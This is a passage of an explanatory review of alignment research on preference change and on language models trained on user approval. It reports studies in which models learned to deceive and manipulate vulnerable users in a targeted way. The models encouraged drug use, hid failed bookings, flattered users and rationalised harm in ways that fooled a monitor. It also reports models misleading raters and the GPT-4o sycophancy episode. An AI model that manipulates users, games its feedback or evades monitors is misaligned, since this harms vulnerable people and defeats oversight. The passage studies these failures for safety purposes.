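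The example shows that maximizing real-time reward can override a preference shared by all of a person's selves, so it can't be defended on the grounds that it simply gives people what they want. Someone could still defend it by arguing that the extra 20 points are real wellbeing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may prefer to change what the person wants, but they think the AI should respect the person's autonomy when all of the person's selves agree.

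Another example casts doubt on whether any general objective can work. Diana is tired and scrolling, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When tired, she scores inaction at +10 and a nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores inaction at −100 and a nudge at +100, and would want the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's, but many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. Any objective that depends only on the mathematics must treat the two alike, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

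Some people will disagree with these verdicts, since nudging Diana may be paternalistic. The argument also depends partly on how much the model leaves out. A fuller description could include what distinguishes exercise from conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant in practice. Their formalism also cannot directly express what people think about being changed, because reward functions score events, not changes from one cognitive state to another.

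The examples are small and use invented numbers. They show that each of the eight objectives can fail, but not how often each would fail with real people, or that no better objective exists. The assumption that designers know people's reward functions is unrealistic, but it strengthens the main conclusion, because even with that knowledge designers would still have to choose which of a person's selves to serve.

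The assumed "do nothing" action is more troublesome. The definitions of influence and natural shifts depend on it, as does ParetoUD, but a recommender always has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as inaction and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. A different baseline would change what counts as influence and which policies ParetoUD allows.

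### Standards instead of preferences

All eight objectives assume that an AI system should serve a person's evaluations from some point in time. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reject this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from their values and reasons. They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards appropriate to its social role, negotiated by the people affected.

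If someone's preferences change only because they learn more, an AI could aim for what they would want if they were better informed. But this doesn't help when someone's preferences drift, or when they deliberately adopt a new way of life or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, because their later preferences need not be better informed than their earlier ones. An AI could instead average over the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves, but it is unclear how to weight them.

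For general-purpose assistants, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant, which doesn't assume it knows what a person wants and helps with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best. It gives a person's values priority over immediate requests where appropriate, and lets those values change through exploration and reflection without manipulating them. They argue that RLHF already works partly like this, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally want it.

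They also point out that if an assistant follows different instructions at different times, and training adds up reward across all of them, the assistant can gain by persuading its user to give instructions that are easier to satisfy. To remedy this, they suggest a system that ranks outcomes only within a given schedule of instructions and has no preference between schedules. It would then have no reason to steer the user towards easier requests, but they say it is unclear how to build this at scale.

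Role standards can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's because they can refer to what the AI does, not just to scores. But the ideal of a good assistant forbids manipulation without specifying which changes are manipulative, so the main difficulty remains. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly asks assistants to distinguish legitimate support from manipulative persuasion, and says that doing so reliably will require significant further research.

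Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, agree that preferences are the wrong target but object to leaving the standards to negotiation, since people with bad values may agree on bad standards. They propose a fixed minimum in which the system aims to be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Honesty has to be a limit, they argue, because a system trained only to improve people's lives would learn to deceive them for their own good. These limits would stop an AI from telling Bob falsehoods or exaggerating the benefits of exercise to Diana, but they wouldn't settle Derek's case, because an assistant could encourage him to write poetry without saying anything false.

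Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, extend DR-MDPs more directly. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations, and that influence is unavoidable anyway. Their model tracks a person's beliefs separately from their preferences, and divides preferences into layers, from momentary wants to lasting values. The system tries to improve the person's wellbeing within limits on how it may change them, which Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences. One of these limits caps the total conflict between the layers over time:

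Σₜ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε

D measures how much the layers disagree at step t, given the person's situation and beliefs sₜ. The number γ can give less weight to conflict further in the future, and ε is the most conflict the designer will tolerate. This limit wouldn't protect Bob, since a contented conspiracy theorist may have no inner conflict. He would have to rely on other limits, such as those on how far the system may shift his beliefs. Kanwal and Tran offer their model as a sketch, and a designer using it would still have to decide how much change is too much.

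## Language models: training on simulated feedback and evidence from real users

The formal theory shows that an objective can reward influence over people, but a system may never learn the rewarded behaviour in training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether small language models would learn it when trained on users' approval. They did part of the work through MATS. Companies have reasons to train this way, since thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are free to collect and training on them could make users more satisfied.

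### The training loop

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already been through safety training. In each round, it held thousands of conversations with simulated users. A second language model took the user's point of view and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs down, then retrained the chat model on those labels. They repeated this with the retrained model until the ratings stopped rising.

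For the retraining, they used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies labelled good more likely and replies labelled bad less likely. KTO can learn from ratings of individual replies, such as those from a thumbs button, whereas RLHF usually requires people to compare two replies to the same prompt.

The conversations began from 128,000 prompts, written by another language model, in four settings:

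| Setting | Starting prompts | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | A user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, gambling or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking help | 12,800 | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | Say the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | 25,600 | A user wonders whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
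| Political questions | 12,800 | A user's question reveals their politics | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Before training, the model almost always behaved properly, except in some action-advice conversations. It could find better-rated replies only through random variation in its output, and its safety training discouraged many of the replies that would have scored highest. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds when all the simulated users were gameable, meaning the model could get positive feedback from them by harmful means. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her how to avoid being noticed.

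Harmful behaviour also increased significantly in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. The effect is therefore not limited to Llama, though all of these models are small by 2026 standards.

Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming, which means winning good ratings by exploiting the rater's weaknesses instead of by helping. They avoid the older term "feedback tampering" because it suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the user, for example in their values. The conversations in their experiments lasted only one or two turns, so the results mostly concern how models exploit weaknesses users already have. They provide little evidence about the slow preference shifts in Carroll's work on recommender systems.

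### Targeting a small minority

Many people who seek help with an addiction would not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. So in the therapy setting, the researchers mixed gameable users, who would reward it, with users who preferred sound advice. Each conversation included notes about the user, like those a chatbot might keep in its memory. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. With only 2% of users gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It treated gameable users about as badly as when they were much more common.

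Being rare doesn't protect gameable users, as a calculation with invented ratings shows. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. Giving everyone sound advice gets an average rating of 7.92, and encouraging everyone gets 2.14. A model that can tell the groups apart can get the highest average, 8.02, by encouraging only the gameable users, because everyone else still receives sound advice.

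Training may pick up the gain in the average even though it is tiny. In a LessWrong post, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers argue that the number of gameable conversations probably matters more than their share. A service with millions of users could have many of them.

Describing a user as gullible might have made the task too easy, so the researchers tried other cues. In one test, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target gameable users even faster. In another, both groups began with identical messages, and the model had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. Half the users in these tests were gameable, so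 the results don't show that a model could pick out a 2% minority from equally subtle cues.

Standard safety tests barely detected the change. The researchers used two tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of truth or the user's good. One checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one, and the other whether it praises an argument or poem more when the user likes it. A third test measures how often a model completes sentences in a toxic way. Training often had little effect on the scores even when every user was gameable, and when only 2% of users in therapy conversations were gameable, the difference from the original model disappeared. The test prompts contain none of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour, so a longer test of the same kind would not help. To detect it, the developer would have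 to examine conversations like those used in training, which outsiders usually can't see.

### Two remedies

The first remedy was to mix examples from existing safety datasets into the training data, which helped little even when they made up 75% of it. In therapy talk, this improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, so a developer relying on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

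The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before retraining. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a list of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked well everywhere.

In therapy talk and political questions, the judge caught most of the harmful replies, but the model learned from the borderline ones that remained. If slightly more indulgent replies consistently get better ratings, training can make a model much more indulgent than any example it was given. According to the researchers' post, the judge was rejecting almost all the therapy-talk conversations by the end of training. The same judge could have kept many of these replies from users, even though it could not stop the model from learning to produce them.

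The judge often failed to recognise the problem in booking help and action advice. The researchers had told it explicitly that hiding a booking error was deceptive, and filtering did stop the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But the model began steering people away from booking instead. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants tickets for an international film festival. The model replies that subtitles can be tiring and suggests starting with a shorter film. This user may never learn that the booking tool failed, whereas a user given a false confirmation would find out on turning up without a ticket. Carroll compares this to a game of "whack a mole", because removing one form of manipulation can lead to a subtler one while the incentive remains.

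### Motivated reasoning

The researchers also asked a therapy model trained with 10% gameable users to reason in a private scratchpad before replying. They gave it the same message from Pedro, a fictional recovering methamphetamine user struggling to stay awake at work, with two different sets of notes about him. When the notes described Pedro as willing to examine how addiction affected his family, the model planned to warn him about relapse. When they described him as dependent on the therapist, it reasoned that methamphetamine would help him keep his job and feel worthy, then told him to take some.

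Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding reasons for a conclusion one already favours. In its reasoning, the model almost always appealed to the user's wellbeing, even when the facts made that absurd. In one test, the model was told that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully after taking methamphetamine. It wrote that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". The researchers had trained the model only on its replies, not on written reasoning. Occasionally, the model stated a harmful aim openly in its reasoning.

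The scratchpad is weak evidence of intent, one of the four axes in Carroll's 2023 analysis, because a model's written reasoning need not reflect what produces its reply. The researchers also used what they call a very extreme prompt, instructing the model to keep asking why it wanted each of its goals, which may have encouraged it to invent motives. In booking help, the model stopped making up booking details when given a scratchpad, though it still didn't mention the error, so the scratchpad is also weak evidence of what the model does without one. A benevolent explanation is equally weak evidence that a reply is safe. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, later found that motivated reasoning increased over RL training and could persuade a small monitoring model to approve replies it would otherwise have flagged.

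### How much simulated users can show

The obvious objection is that language models, rather than real people, played the users and supplied the ratings, following the researchers' prompts. Williams and colleagues admit that some features were unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and in the action-advice scenario, users who took the harmful action had a good experience and could then rate the chatbot more highly.

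They reply that their argument needs only a small minority of real users to give gameable feedback. This is plausible, since some people reward validation, some rate a reply before its bad effects appear, and nobody can see everything a chatbot does. The 2% result makes this a good answer to the complaint that most people aren't like the simulated users, but it is weaker against doubts about the feedback itself. Real ratings are sparse and inconsistent, while the simulated ones came from language models that followed fixed instructions. User ratings were also the only reward in the main experiments, whereas companies combine several kinds of reward. The experiments therefore show that training on ratings can cause targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in practice.

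The researchers also tried optimization horizons of up to ten steps, which should allow slower kinds of influence, but harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, which may be right, but it means the result isn't evidence for or against the theory about optimization horizons.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, provide some of the missing evidence from real people. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked 45 people to judge whether the outputs were correct. RLHF raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, but barely improved accuracy. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 points on the passage questions and 18 on the programs.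 The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty code that passed the simple checks people tend to run.

This result is causal, because the researchers compared the same models before and after training and didn't ask them to mislead anyone. It also illustrates the flaw in final reward, which a model can earn by winning over the rater by the end. But the evaluators had only three minutes for a passage and ten for a program, and might have caught more errors with more time. Their ratings also weren't used to train the models. The reward came from a model of earlier human judgements or, for programs, from two simple tests. Williams and colleagues argue that user feedback should be easier to game than feedback from paid raters, because a chatbot usually has some information about its user but none about a rater.

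*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency in a larger model trained against automated graders. As RL continued, versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training increasingly favored what they believed the grader rewarded over what users or developers wanted.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift.

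OpenAI's tests also missed the problem, much as the standard tests did in the simulations. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because the users had responded well.

This is evidence that training caused harmful behaviour in a deployed chatbot. It is less clear how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and its account doesn't separate their effects. The behaviour was also general sycophancy, with no sign that the model had learned to single out vulnerable users. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might discourage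 flattery that people soon tire of, but Carroll's theory of horizons suggests it could also reward slower forms of influence.

In The Washington Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025), Carroll said the commercial incentives had been clear, but that given the risks, Carroll had not expected the practice to become common among major labs so soon. Carroll also argued that harm from chatbots could be harder to detect than harm from social media, where views and likes are public. If a chatbot failed as the simulated therapist did, most users would see only reasonable answers, and only the company could find the harmful conversations. These remarks are predictions based on the simulations, not reports of manipulation found in a deployed system.

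### What real users reward and how chatbots affect them

Anthropic has since looked for harmful patterns in its own users' conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or lead the user to act against their values. The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, found in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

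In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their values, probably because users often expressed regret in those conversations, but above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Like Alice's approval of her assistant, these ratings are poor evidence that the influence was good for users, who may not have noticed it.

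Sharma and colleagues found that conversations that may harm people can get better ratings from real users, which is a condition for feedback gaming. They did not show that training on those ratings produced the conversations. Users often asked for verdicts or ready-made messages themselves, and the people who leave ratings may not be typical. The data also can't show how the same user would have rated a better reply.

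Another part of the study suggests that training does not have to pass on this incentive. The researchers used 360 artificial prompts, designed to invite disempowering answers, to test a preference model, the learned reward function used in RLHF. Anthropic had trained this one to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. The preference model was therefore less of a problem than raw user ratings would suggest, but it didn't reliably discourage disempowering replies.

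The UK AI Security Institute has run randomised experiments on how chatbots affect people. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) summarises trials with nearly 100,000 participants. About 16,000 of them played games in which they had a reason to hide information from an AI, and the systems were better than humans at extracting it. In a persuasion study with 77,000 people, additional training made small, open models as persuasive as frontier ones. This shows that training can increase influence. However, the researchers were aiming for that result, so the study doesn't show that training for approval would produce it by accident.

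The institute's study of attachment is closest to Carroll's original question, because it followed people over time. For a month, 3,500 participants talked to models that the researchers had made more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Participants came to want more AI companionship while enjoying it less, and moderately relationship-seeking models produced the strongest attachment. Emotional conversations improved people's mood immediately but had no lasting psychological or social benefit. Random assignment makes the study good evidence that a chatbot's behaviour can change what people want. But the researchers set that behaviour directly, so the experiment did not test whether training for approval would lead to it. Gausen thinks it could, because training on short-term preferences may select for features that people like at first but that harm them later.
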